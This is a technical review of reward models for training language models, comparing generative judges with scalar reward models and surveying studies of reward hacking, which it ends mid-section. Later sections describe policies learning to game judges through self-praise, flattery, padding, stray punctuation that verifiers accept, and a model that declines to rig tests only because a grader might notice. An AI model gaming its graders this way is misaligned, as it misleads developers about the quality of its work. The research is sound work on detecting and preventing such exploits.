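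*AudioRSI* (2026) also combines self-judging with a check on the answer, in this case for questions about audio recordings. A copy of the policy compares the reasoning behind every pair of responses, and the total reward is

total reward = outcome reward + α × share of comparisons won,

where α sets the weight of the self-judgement. The outcome reward keeps the policy focused on correct answers, and the comparisons separate responses that would otherwise tie.

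An essay has no tests or answer key to play this role, so a self-judge's mistakes could have more influence. *RecurSE* (2026) lets a judge train itself. The judge marks a response against a rubric, then a copy of the judge checks the judge's reasoning against a second set of criteria and provides the reward. The copy receives the new weights after each update. Training needs no correct labels, but both the judge and its copy may fail to penalise a mistake that the judge can't recognise.

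### Keeping more of the critique

Most of these systems train the policy only on the judge's score and discard its critique. Even if the critique identifies an invented statistic in an essay's third paragraph, GRPO applies the same advantage to every token, so a low score also makes the essay's good opening less likely. The policy learns what was wrong only from differences in score across many responses and training steps.

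*Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* uses the judge's diagnosis of faults to weight tokens in the GRPO update. The task is to build interactive web applications, and the judge checks the source code against a rubric. When it finds a fault, it also identifies the code that probably caused it. If the response has a negative advantage, tokens in that code get a weight of 3, related code gets 1.5 and everything else gets 1. If the advantage is positive, that code and related code get a weight of 1 and everything else gets 1.2.

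For the essays, this would triple the worst essay's advantage from −1.75 to −5.25 on an invented statistic and leave it at −1.75 on the rest of the text. If the best essay contained the same fault, the statistic would get +1.75 and the other text +2.10, so the update would still reinforce the fault, but less than the rest of the essay.

The weights raised the share of applications that passed a benchmark from 33.00% to 41.25%, with the same graded reward in both cases. Another version, which always penalised the faulty code, even in good responses, reached 37.00%. This is good evidence that locating faults can help training. But some faults in essays lack the definite location that many faults in code have. A judge can locate an invented statistic, but it may not be able to identify which sentences make an essay tedious.

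Another approach shows the critique to the policy and asks for a second attempt. In a comparison in *R³L* (2026), Critique-GRPO writes eight responses, eight critiques and eight full revisions, then trains on the original responses and the best revision. R³L uses less computation because it writes only four responses and four short reflections, then restarts each attempt from the point where the reflection suggests a change instead of rewriting the whole response. It scored higher than Critique-GRPO on all five benchmarks, but these tested maths and tasks in simulated environments, where a program can usually check success.

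For writing, *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) trains the model that writes the critiques. The policy drafts a response, the critic comments on it and the policy revises it. The paper tests three ways to reward the critic:

- A judge scores the critique alone on six qualities, including whether it is specific and constructive.
- A judge compares the draft with the revision without seeing the critique, and gives 1 for an improvement, 0.5 for no clear change and 0 if the revision is worse.
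- A judge sees everything and scores whether the critique identified a real weakness and the revision fixed it.

Scoring the critique alone could reward sensible advice that the policy can't follow. Comparing only the draft and the revision could reward an empty critique, because the policy might have improved the essay anyway. The combined score is meant to avoid both problems by rewarding improvements that followed from the advice. It still relies on a judge to decide whether the essay improved, so a critic could learn to recommend changes that the judge rates highly but that don't help the reader.

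## Generative and scalar reward models compared

A scalar reward model takes much less compute to run than a generative judge because it doesn't write a critique. A generative judge gives reasons that people can read, and it may be more accurate and cope better with unfamiliar requests. These advantages are hard to test fairly because the models compared often differ in size, training data or computing time as well as in design.

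### The DeepSeek comparison

Liu and colleagues came close to a fair test by building several alternatives to DeepSeek-GRM-27B on the same base model, Gemma-2-27B, and training them on as much of the same data as each format allowed. They tested all the models on four sets of labelled responses. RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning; RMB covers helpfulness and harmlessness; PPE Preference records which responses people preferred; and PPE Correctness uses questions with checkable answers.

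| Model | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar (DeepSeek-BTRM-27B) | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| LLM-as-a-judge, which only picks a winner | 83.4 | 64.2 | 58.8 | 64.8 | 67.8 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B, one judgement | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B, 32 judgements | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.0 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B, 32 judgements, filtered | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

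With a single judgement, the generative model beat the scalar one by 1.3 points when it always picked the most likely next token. When it sampled tokens instead, which it must do to produce varied critiques, a single judgement averaged 67.9, slightly below the scalar model. It took a clear lead only with many judgements, and the best result also required the meta reward model to filter them. The meta reward model is scalar, so the strongest system in the table combines both kinds.

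The scalar model did better on both PPE sets, and the generative model's lead in the overall average depends on RMB. Without RMB, the scalar model would have led by about two points, 72.2 to 70.2. Liu and colleagues suggest that scalar models pick up hidden features of good reasoning, whereas a generative judge has to reason well enough to find the mistakes.

The training data also differed slightly. The generative judge learned from about a million additional general instruction examples, which a scalar model couldn't use because they contain no preferences. Without them, the judge's average after its first training stage fell from 68.8 to 63.3.

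A model's score on a single benchmark can differ greatly from its average. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a public scalar model, scored 94.1 on RewardBench, higher than any model in the table. But it scored only 56.6 on each PPE set, and its average of 66.9 was lower than any average in the table. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that RewardBench may reward the wrong skill. In its maths questions, the preferred responses put the answer in a box and the others put it after a heading, so a model could learn to look for the box.

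### Newer benchmarks

*RewardBench 2* (2025) introduced a harder successor to RewardBench, on which models score about 20 points lower on average. A judge must pick the best of four responses instead of the better of two. *RLLM* (Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues) reports that the leading public reward model on this benchmark at the time of the study was Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model with only 8 billion parameters.

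Generative judges can also do well with few parameters. *CE-RM* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter judge that scored 74.6 with one judgement and 76.3 when averaging four. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much more general model, scored 75.9.

One generative judge writes its criteria from the request alone, then applies them to every response. The same method raised the score of a larger model, Qwen3-Max, from 76.7 to 79.8. On the original RewardBench, which has two responses per request, the gain was only 0.6 points. This is probably because a judge that writes new criteria for each response may hold responses to different standards, which matters more when there are more of them to compare. Scoring a GRPO group of eight essays would have the same problem.

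Much higher scores on RewardBench 2 usually come from a pairwise version of the benchmark. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) reports pairwise scores of 93.4 for GPT-5, 93.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 92.0 for Gemini 3 Pro. If a judge is right on 92% of pairs and its errors are independent, it will prefer the best response to all three others only about 78% of the time (0.92³). The pairwise scores therefore don't show that these judges are far ahead of the best scalar model. All these results predate the current generation of general models.

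*HelpSteer3-Preference* compares generative and scalar reward models more directly. NVIDIA collected more than 40,000 human comparisons and trained both kinds of model on the same subsets. Two of the tests were RM-Bench, which checks whether a judge can avoid being swayed by length and formatting, and JudgeBench, which checks whether it can recognise correct answers to difficult questions.

| Training data | RM-Bench, scalar | RM-Bench, generative | JudgeBench, scalar | JudgeBench, generative |
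|---|---|---|---|---|
| English subsets | 79.9 | 82.8 | 73.7 | 73.4 |
| Multilingual subset | 82.4 | 84.2 | 69.4 | 72.3 |
| All subsets | 78.5 | 82.7 | 68.9 | 75.1 |

The generative model did better in five of the six comparisons, but it and the scalar models started from different models. The scalar models started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model. Wang, Zeng and colleagues tried to train a generative judge from the same model and failed, so they switched to a related 49-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA had already trained to reason. They concluded that a generative judge has to start from a reasoning model. DeepSeek's success with Gemma-2-27B, which is not a reasoning model, suggests this isn't always true.

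The different starting points may explain where the gains came from. With the multilingual data, the generative model scored 91.9 on RM-Bench's maths section and the scalar model 82.4. The generative model also led on code, but the scalar model led on chat by 86.2 to 77.2. With the other two datasets, the generative model again led on maths and code but gained almost nothing on chat. Its overall advantage therefore came from problems with checkable answers, where reasoning ability helps most. The chat scores are more relevant to judging an essay, and they give no reason to prefer a generative judge.

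### Transfer to new kinds of request

The early evidence for generative judges was strongest on requests unlike those in the training data. Mahan and colleagues built all their models on Llama-3.1-8B. When trained on UltraFeedback, the generative and scalar models both scored about 73% to 74% on held-out UltraFeedback pairs. On RewardBench, which was not used for training, STaR-DPO, a generative judge that writes out its reasoning, scored 81.9%, while the scalar model scored below 78.9%.

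In that comparison, STaR-DPO used 32 votes per pair. Voting added 3.8 points on RewardBench, so with a single judgement STaR-DPO would have scored about 78% and may have had little or no lead over the scalar model.

In the second experiment, Mahan and colleagues trained the models on UltraInteract, a dataset of maths, code and logic problems. The scalar model did better on held-out problems from that dataset, about 94% to 90.2%. But on RewardBench's reasoning questions it did worse than chance, while STaR-DPO scored 87.2%. Voting added only about five points here, so it explains little of the gap. The scalar model had probably learned features that marked good solutions in UltraInteract but meant something else in RewardBench.

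These results are from 2024, and newer scalar models do much better on reasoning questions. The older results still show that a scalar model can score very well on data like its training data and fail completely on slightly different data. A generative judge is less likely to fail this way because it can still use what its base model learned before preference training.

### Cost, ties and repeated sampling

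Wang, Zeng and colleagues estimate that a generative judge uses more than 100 times as much computation per judgement as a scalar model. A scalar model does the equivalent of generating one token, while a judge may generate hundreds. This estimate excludes the computation both models use to read the request and the response, so the difference in total computation is much smaller when the judge writes a short critique of a long essay. The judge still takes far longer, because a model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one after another.

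Scalar scores are also finer than the whole numbers many judges give. Hu and colleagues let their judge score from 0 to 10 in half points, which gives 21 possible scores. They found that smaller steps, such as 0.1, often produced scores with little basis in the evidence. A scalar model's extra decimal places may have no better basis, but this can't be seen from the score alone.

Averaging four judgements raised the CE-RM judge's overall score on five benchmarks from 77.4 to 80.2. The gains were largest on the three benchmarks that make no special allowance for ties, so some of the improvement probably came from breaking ties.

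A scalar model gives a stable score the first time. Generative judges improve with repeated judgements, but the benefit shrinks quickly. After the first eight judgements, the next 24 raised the DeepSeek judge's average by only 0.4 points. In NVIDIA's tests, 32 judgements raised the best generative results from 84.2 to 85.5 on RM-Bench and from 75.1 to 78.6 on JudgeBench.

During policy training, the computation used for repeated judgements could instead generate more responses. Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and tested it on the creative writing section of Arena-Hard. With four responses per request and one judgement of each, the policy scored 42.9. Judging each response four times raised the score to 48.0, while generating eight responses and judging each once raised it to 49.1. The eight-response setup needed 8 judgements per request instead of 16, but twice as many responses.

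### What a critique reveals

A developer can check the critique that a generative reward model writes. If the critique lists a made-up statistic in an essay as a strength, the developer can see the mistake, whereas a scalar score of 6.4 would not reveal it. But the critique may not contain the real reason for the score.

Lai and colleagues illustrate the problem with a user who froze during a presentation. One response sympathises and offers a short list of advice, while the other mentions the amygdala and tells the user to practise more. The judge rightly prefers the first response, but its stated reason is that a bulleted list is easy to scan. Lai and colleagues call a right verdict with unsound reasons "spurious correctness".

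Researchers checked judges' critiques against reference explanations to measure how often correct verdicts came with reasons that didn't match. On RewardBench 2, this happened in 18.3% of the correct verdicts from a 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 judge and 3.4% of those from GPT-5 with reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rate, 1.7%, but that figure is hard to trust because Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the references and graded the critiques.

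*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared judge models' critiques with explanations written by people. About 44% of the correct verdicts from a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 judge came with a flawed critique, as did 26% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Here too, a Gemini model compared the critiques with the human explanations. It agreed with human labels about 92% of the time, in a sample of only 49 critiques.

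Both studies test whether the stated reasons are good, but neither can show that those reasons caused the verdict. A model's stated reasons may have little effect on its verdict, as with DeepSeek's critique-out-loud model, whose scores hardly moved when its critiques changed.

A more direct way to find the cause is to change one feature of a response and see whether the score changes, which also works on scalar models. NVIDIA's English scalar model preferred the better of two concise responses 84.6% of the time, but 59.8% of the time when the worse response was made longer. For the multilingual model, the same change lowered the rate only from 84.7% to 78.3%. Developers can therefore measure a scalar model's length bias without a written explanation, and a generative judge needs the same test even if its critiques never mention length.

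### Policies trained with each kind

NVIDIA's generative judges were more accurate than its scalar models, but Wang, Zeng and colleagues trained policies only with the scalar models. They considered the generative judges much less practical for reinforcement learning because of the compute required. NVIDIA has since used generative judges for its Nemotron 3 models, so it evidently came to think the compute was manageable. Its reports don't compare the resulting policies with ones trained on a scalar reward.

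*RLLM*, a study from Meta, compared several sources of reward, including scalar models and a generative judge, by training Qwen3-1.7B on maths problems without reference answers. The policy averaged 35.2% on competition problems before training, 36.1% after training with the best scalar model, and 43.4% after training with a generative judge.

This large gap can't be attributed to written judgements alone, because the models also differed in size and training. The generative judge had 32 billion parameters, compared with 7 or 8 billion for the scalar models. It had also trained on 18,774 examples of the policy's own responses, labelled by an even larger model, while the scalar models were used as released. When Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues trained the same judge on responses from other models instead, its training no longer led to better policies. A scalar model might also have improved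 with training on the policy's own responses, but they didn't test this.

Two other runs used judges closer in size to the scalar models. An untrained Llama-3.1-8B judge led to a score of 35.7%, about the same as the 36.0% from Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model built on the same Llama model. An untrained Qwen3-1.7B judge led to 38.8%, higher than any of the scalar models, even though it is much smaller. So for maths, a judge that reasons well can work better than a larger scalar model.

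For tasks without checkable answers, the policy trained on 1,000 real chat requests. An untrained copy of Qwen3-1.7B compared the policy's responses in pairs, while the scalar models scored them one at a time. These results are for policies trained to reason before answering, and GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 evaluated them.

| Source of reward | AlpacaEval, length-adjusted | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing |
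|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 37.5 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Athene, scalar, 8B | 38.0 | 4.3 | 15.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, scalar, 8B | 43.0 | 6.0 | 8.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, generative | 43.9 | 8.5 | 14.7 |

The generative judge had a clear advantage on hard prompts. In creative writing, Athene was slightly ahead, but the difference was within the margin of error. The paper's summary chart compares the generative judge only with Skywork, which makes its advantage in writing look much larger than it was. With policies trained to answer immediately, the generative judge came first on all three tests, but its lead over Athene in writing was again within the margin of error.

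The judge in this experiment was less than a quarter the size of the scalar models, which counts in its favour. But it needs 56 written judgements to compare every pair of eight responses in both orders, while a scalar model needs only eight quick passes. The evaluators were language models too, so they may share biases with the generative judge that people don't have.

*CE-RM* trained all its policies with generative judges, so it can't show whether generative or scalar reward models work better. With four responses per request, the policy trained with its 4-billion-parameter judge scored 42.9 on creative writing, while the policy trained with CompassJudger1-32B, an older generative model eight times the size, scored 27.1. This is good evidence that training with a small judge can produce a useful policy.

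### Why accuracy doesn't predict training value

The same experiments give reason to doubt that a more accurate reward model trains a better policy. CompassJudger1-32B averaged 56.5 on five reward-model benchmarks and the CE-RM judge averaged 77.4, but the policies trained with them scored 75.0 and 75.7 on the general requests in the original version of Arena-Hard. The CE-RM policy had a larger lead in creative writing.

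Scalar models show a similar mismatch between benchmark scores and the quality of the policies they train. Skywork-Reward-V2 led RewardBench 2 but trained a much weaker creative writer than Athene did. In NVIDIA's experiments, the multilingual scalar model had the highest RM-Bench score, 82.4, and its policy scored 69.8 on Arena-Hard. An older NVIDIA model scored only 70.7 on RM-Bench, but its policy scored 80.7 on Arena-Hard. Each policy was trained on requests from its own reward model's training data, which may explain part of the difference.

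*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores were correlated with worse policies. *RewardBench 2* reports a strong positive correlation between scores on its own questions and policy quality. A better benchmark can therefore help, but Skywork's results suggest that even RewardBench 2 can't be used to choose a reward model for a particular task.

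Lai and colleagues trained two Qwen3-8B policies, each with a different generative judge, and the two judges had nearly identical benchmark scores. RRM-32B scored 88.5 on the pairwise version of RewardBench 2 and Qwen3-14B scored 87.9, with similarly small differences on two other tests. Both policies earned steadily rising rewards, but on separate tests the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the results of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

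On a benchmark of human preferences, 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had unsound reasons, compared with 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's. Two judges are too few to establish that this difference caused the collapse. But Lai and colleagues also trained judges with a reward that required both the right verdict and reasons matching a reference. For a 14-billion-parameter judge, 29.2% of correct verdicts then had unsound reasons, compared with 46.9% when the reward depended only on the verdict. Policies trained with the new judges also did better. So critiques can help in choosing a judge even if they don't fully explain any one score.

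In creative writing, Raychev and colleagues found that some partly trained judges produced better policies than their more accurate final versions. The policy trained with their finished 4-billion-parameter judge peaked at 803 on the Elo scale, which is based on wins in pairwise comparisons, then fell to 501 by step 460. The policy trained with the much less accurate untrained judge was at 542 by then. Another language model decided the comparisons, so these ratings may not match readers' preferences.

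One reason for the mismatch is that accuracy counts all errors equally. Suppose one judge makes random mistakes on 10% of essay pairs, while another is wrong on only 3% but always favours an invented statistic. The second judge is more accurate but may train the worse policy, because the policy can earn higher scores by inventing statistics, whereas random mistakes give it nothing consistent to learn. Benchmarks also use a fixed set of responses, usually from other models, while the policy's own writing changes throughout training.

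### When a scalar model is the better choice

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an equal comparison on writing. It trained models of both kinds and similar size on 43,827 pairs of Reddit stories. An 8-billion-parameter scalar model agreed with readers' votes on 78% of new pairs, as did a 7-billion-parameter generative judge that answers with a single token. A version that writes its reasoning first reached only 72%, but it was trained to imitate GPT-4.1's explanations, which is a weak way to train a judge. The best untrained judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73%.

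With enough labelled stories, then, a scalar model was at least as accurate as a generative one and did not need to write a critique. The checklist experiments by Viswanathan and colleagues had a similar result, with the scalar model beating the judge that used no checklist on four of the five tests.

A scalar model is therefore the better choice when a developer needs to score many responses and has many preference labels for the kind of text the policy will write. The labels are the harder requirement to meet. Fein and colleagues had their scalar model rank new stories by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, then showed people its highest- and lowest-ranked stories for each prompt. People preferred the higher-ranked story 56.4% of the time, far below the 78% agreement on Reddit stories. No generative judge was tested this way, so the result doesn't show that one would have done better.

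A developer can reduce this problem by collecting new labels on the policy's own responses during training. If that is too expensive, or if the standard for a good response keeps changing, a generative judge is easier to adapt because the developer can rewrite its instructions. A generative judge also has an advantage on questions where careful reasoning can expose a mistake. For a fixed kind of writing with plenty of recent labels, the money is probably better spent on a scalar model and larger groups of responses.

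## How policies learn to exploit a judge

Whether the reward comes from a scalar model or a generative judge, training moves the policy toward whatever scores well, including text that scores well for bad reasons. For example, a policy asked for an essay on closing town centres to cars might write twice as much as needed and repeat the main point in every paragraph. It might also compliment the user on choosing such an important topic, describe its own argument as balanced and thorough, and end by offering to add a section on cycling. Any of these habits can raise a judge's score without making the essay better.

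### One exploit after another

*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to predict the next line of everyday conversations. Another copy of the same model judged each prediction against the line a person had written. It gave up to one point for matching the meaning and up to one for including all the same information.

The average reward rose to about 1.4 out of 2, or about 1.8 when the policy reasoned before answering. Two people compared 100 predictions from each model with the real lines, without knowing which was which. The untrained model won 36.5% of these comparisons, and the two policies trained with the judge won none. A version of the model trained to imitate the real lines won 47.25%, so the model's size was not the obstacle.

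The policies wrote long monologues, kept reaffirming what the other speaker had said, asked needless questions and copied recent lines word for word. They also put alternative replies in parentheses. This makes sense because a reply with several options is more likely to contain the information in the real line, and the information score did not penalize extra material. Gandhi and colleagues blocked some of the simpler exploits with filters and added a reward based on length, but these changes led to other exploits.

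The judge had looked adequate before training. On both criteria, its scores correlated above 0.5 with those of Claude Opus 4.5, whose scores correlated above 0.5 with human ratings. But a judge with correlations at that level could still make many errors, and the ratings covered ordinary replies, not the strange ones the policy later produced. The exploits worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers had considered too expensive to use in training.

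### CHERRL: adding a known bias

In an ordinary training run, it is hard to tell which bias produced which habit. A judge has many biases at once, and nobody knows the true quality of the responses. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CHERRL that adds one known bias to a judge's score:

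biased score = clean score + α × b.

The clean score is an ordinary judge's grade against a rubric. A second judge looks for one chosen feature, and b is 1 if it finds the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The bonus size, α, was 0.5 in the main experiments. The policy trains on the biased score, while the researchers also record the clean one.

Suppose four essays have clean scores of 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8, and only the weakest contains self-praise. With the clean scores, GRPO would give that essay an advantage of −1.41. The judge's bonus for self-praise raises its score to 0.9 and its advantage to +1.35, while the best essay's advantage falls from +1.41 to +0.58, so the update favours the worst essay.

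Wang and colleagues tested four features: particular words, a particular layout, phrases of blessing and explicit self-praise. They trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two datasets, VerInstruct (instruction-following) and HealthBench, for eight runs in total. They used Qwen3.5-27B for both judging roles.

"Clean" here means only that the score has no bonus. Qwen3.5-27B has its own biases, and the clean score would also rise if the policy exploited them.

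### When exploitation begins

Wang and colleagues tracked the average gap between the biased and clean scores, and the share of high-scoring responses that had the feature. The average gap equals α times the share of all responses with the feature, so with α at 0.5, a gap of 0.1 means that a fifth of all responses have it. Exploitation begins at the first step where each measure passes its threshold. Since any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 pairs of thresholds and took the step that came up most often.

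The policy exploited the judge in six of the eight runs. In these runs, the biased score kept rising after the onset, while the clean score fell or levelled off.

| Feature | Dataset | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessings | HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words | HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 |
| Particular words | VerInstruct | 1.09 | 116 |
| Layout | VerInstruct | 0.86 | 301 |
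| Self-praise | HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio measures whether the feature tends to accompany good answers. It comes from the first 60 steps, before exploitation began in any run, and counts an answer as good if its clean score is above 0.5:

odds ratio = odds of the feature in good answers / odds of the feature in other answers.

An odds ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in good and weaker answers. If 10% of the weaker answers contained self-praise, an odds ratio of 0.53 would mean that about 5.6% of the good ones did.

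On each dataset, the policy started using features with higher odds ratios sooner, probably because GRPO reinforces whole responses. If blessings appear in good answers as often as in bad ones, rewards for good answers don't discourage them, and the bonus quickly makes them more common. Self-praise appeared mostly in weaker answers, so the clean part of the reward discouraged it.

This pattern fits all six runs, but that is a small sample. With three features per dataset, the right order would appear on both datasets by chance about once in 36 tries. The datasets also share features, so they are not fully independent tests. The order stayed the same when Wang and colleagues changed α to 0.3 or 1.0 in some of the runs, although exploitation began earlier with larger bonuses.

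### How fast an exploit spreads

In five of the six runs, the feature spread quickly once exploitation began, rising by at least 40% within 100 steps. The exception was the layout, which took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of responses, whatever the size of the bonus.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the policy had trouble producing the layout. They prompted the untrained Qwen3-4B for each feature directly, 300 times. It produced the particular words every time, blessings 98.7% of the time and self-praise 95% of the time, but the layout only 66% of the time. The explanation rests on a single case, since only the layout spread slowly, but it is plausible because GRPO can reinforce only what the policy writes.

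GRPO's rescaling may help explain why the size of the bonus made so little difference to the speed. Among equally good responses, a bonus of 0.3 gives the same advantages as a bonus of 1.

The policy did not exploit the judge in two runs, the one testing blessings on VerInstruct and the one testing the layout on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suggest that these features are rare in responses to such requests and that the policy might have found them with more training. A run without visible exploitation is therefore weak evidence that the judge has no bias to exploit.

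### What the policy loses

Wang and colleagues also tested the policies on benchmarks related to their training. IFBench measures instruction-following.

| Training | IFBench, after VerInstruct | HealthBench, after HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Clean score only | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for particular words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for layout | 27.3 | no exploitation |
| Bonus for blessings | no exploitation | 43.2 |
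| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

After training on VerInstruct, every policy that had exploited the bonus followed instructions worse than the untrained model. On HealthBench, the policies that had learned to use particular words or blessings still improved, but less than half as much as with clean training. Self-praise reduced performance the most on both datasets, although policies learned it last.

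The damage may not show up on a general benchmark. On Arena-Hard, the self-praising policy from VerInstruct scored 10.5, above both the untrained model (10.3) and the policy trained on clean scores (8.5). Wang and colleagues suspect that the language model that grades Arena-Hard rewards some of the same habits. They also used the CHERRL runs to test an agent that searches training logs for the start of reward hacking.

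### Predicting the first exploit

CHERRL's odds ratios come from the training run, so a developer can't use them to anticipate exploits before training. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict before training which of a judge's weaknesses a policy would exploit first. Their judges decide whether the answer to a maths problem matches a reference answer. Such judges sometimes accept text that contains no answer, such as stray punctuation or a bare assurance that the solution is correct. Lyu and colleagues studied 14 such patterns.

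A pattern can earn a reward only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues multiply these two rates to get the pattern's exposure. Multiplied by the number of responses in a training step, exposure gives the expected number of wrongly rewarded responses:

rewarded cases per step = production rate × false-positive rate × responses per step.

The production rate is the share of the starting policy's responses that consist of the pattern. The false-positive rate is how often the judge wrongly accepts it. Each training step had 256 responses, 8 for each of 32 problems. If the policy produces a pattern 1.5% of the time and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, about 2.3 responses per step are rewarded for the pattern (0.015 × 0.6 × 256).

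A pattern that the judge accepts 90% of the time but the policy produces only 0.3% of the time would earn about 0.7 rewards per step. One that the judge accepts only 10% of the time but the policy produces 4% of the time would earn about 1.0. The pattern that earns 2.3 rewards per step should therefore take hold first, even though the judge accepts the first of these at a higher rate and the policy produces the second more often.

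### Testing the prediction

The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, produced the patterns by itself in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so even a judge that accepted them all would have given them fewer than 0.03 rewards per step. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing about a quarter of them with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these percentages across three starting policies to separate the patterns' production rates from the judges' false-positive rates.

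The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main training runs, which used seven judges. In all 12, the first pattern to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern had the judge's highest false-positive rate in only six of the 12 runs and the highest production rate in two. The lowest level at which any pattern took hold in these runs was 1.92 expected rewards per step, so the example with 2.3 is only just above it.

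Exposure adds less to predictions of whether policies will exploit a pattern at all. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, exposure ranked an exploited pattern above an unexploited one 97.4% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the false-positive rate alone. A judge's overall accuracy did not help predict exploitation. On hard problems, policies exploited a verifier with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but exploited the model it was built from, which had 93.3% accuracy, in only one.

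Lyu and colleagues also recorded predictions for ten further runs before training. In six of these they planted only two patterns, in a total of 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in all six. In the other four they blocked one pattern with a rule, and exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in three. Blocking a pattern that had been exploited first in an earlier run delayed the first exploit by only 10 steps in one case and 20 in another, because the policy exploited a different pattern instead. The filters in the dialogue study had a similar effect.

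When a pattern took hold was also related to how often it had been rewarded. In the main runs, a pattern had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times by that point. At a constant 2.3 rewards per step, 300 rewards would take about 130 steps, but it usually takes fewer because each reward makes the pattern more common.

Exposure predicts only which pattern the policy exploits first. In some runs, a pattern with a higher false-positive rate later replaced the first one. Once the first pattern fills most of a group, GRPO compares every other response with it, so a pattern that the judge accepts more often can still become more common.

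### Why hard prompts matter

In the main runs, policies exploited the judges only on hard problems, which the untrained policy had solved just once or twice in eight attempts. But the judges accepted the patterns equally often on easier problems, which it had solved five to seven times.

GRPO's formula suggests why. If the judge accepts a share q of the responses in a group of eight, each accepted response gets an advantage of

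√(7(1 − q) / 8q).

This version uses the sample standard deviation, so its values differ slightly from the population formula's. If the judge accepts only one of the eight, q is 0.125 and the advantage is 2.47. If it accepts six, q is 0.75 and the advantage is 0.54. On a hard problem, a meaningless response may be the only one in its group to earn a reward, and the update then moves strongly toward it. On an easy problem, several correct solutions also earn the reward, so the update toward the meaningless response is weaker. With the judges that policies could exploit, an accepted response early in training had about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard problems as on easy ones. But the two sets of problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

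For essays, the equivalent of a hard problem is probably a request on which every attempt that doesn't exploit the judge scores poorly. A flattering sentence that adds two points would stand out more there than among essays that already score 8 or 9.

The study doesn't test this. It used one small policy, planted patterns, and mathematics problems with reference answers. An essay judge also has no false-positive rate in this sense, because no answer key shows which essays it should have rejected. A developer could instead add self-praise to existing essays, measure how many points the judge's score rises, and multiply that by how often the policy praises itself. The result would be a rough guide at best, since self-praise may affect scores differently in different essays.

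The general idea fits CHERRL. Its second judge gives the bonus whenever it detects the feature, so a feature's exposure would depend mainly on how often the policy writes it. If the layout and the blessings were rare, as Wang and colleagues suspect, their exposure would have been low in the two runs where nothing happened.

### Reward hacking and reward-seeking

A policy can exploit a judge without representing the judge. If essays that praise themselves score higher, GRPO makes self-praise more common, as it would any other feature that raises the score. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes this from reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts accordingly.

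Reward hacking and reward-seeking can each occur without the other. In a well-known case of reward hacking, a program playing a boat-racing game went in circles to collect points, with no concept of a reward. Meinke's example of reward-seeking without reward hacking is a model that could rig its code to pass a set of tests but decides against it because a grader would probably notice. The model does what the developer wanted, but it would lose its reason to do so if it thought nobody was checking.

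*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tries to measure this tendency. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader prefers. Reading a model's reasoning is not enough to measure this, because a model can act on such a belief without writing it down.

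Their method changes the belief and checks whether the behaviour follows. They fine-tune one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks in which the grader prefers one style of Python code, list comprehensions, while users prefer another, for-loops. A second copy trains on documents with the preferences reversed. Both copies then write code for the same tasks, and the researchers calculate

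grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate when users prefer them.

If the first copy uses comprehensions 90% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 60 percentage points in the grader's favour. The documents need to describe a grader whose preferences conflict with someone else's, because a helpful model might otherwise assume that users want whatever the grader rewards. The researchers did not state the grader's preference in the prompt, since a capable model might not believe it or might treat it as a test.

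To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please a known party: the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party each time on short Python tasks.

### What happened during OpenAI's training run

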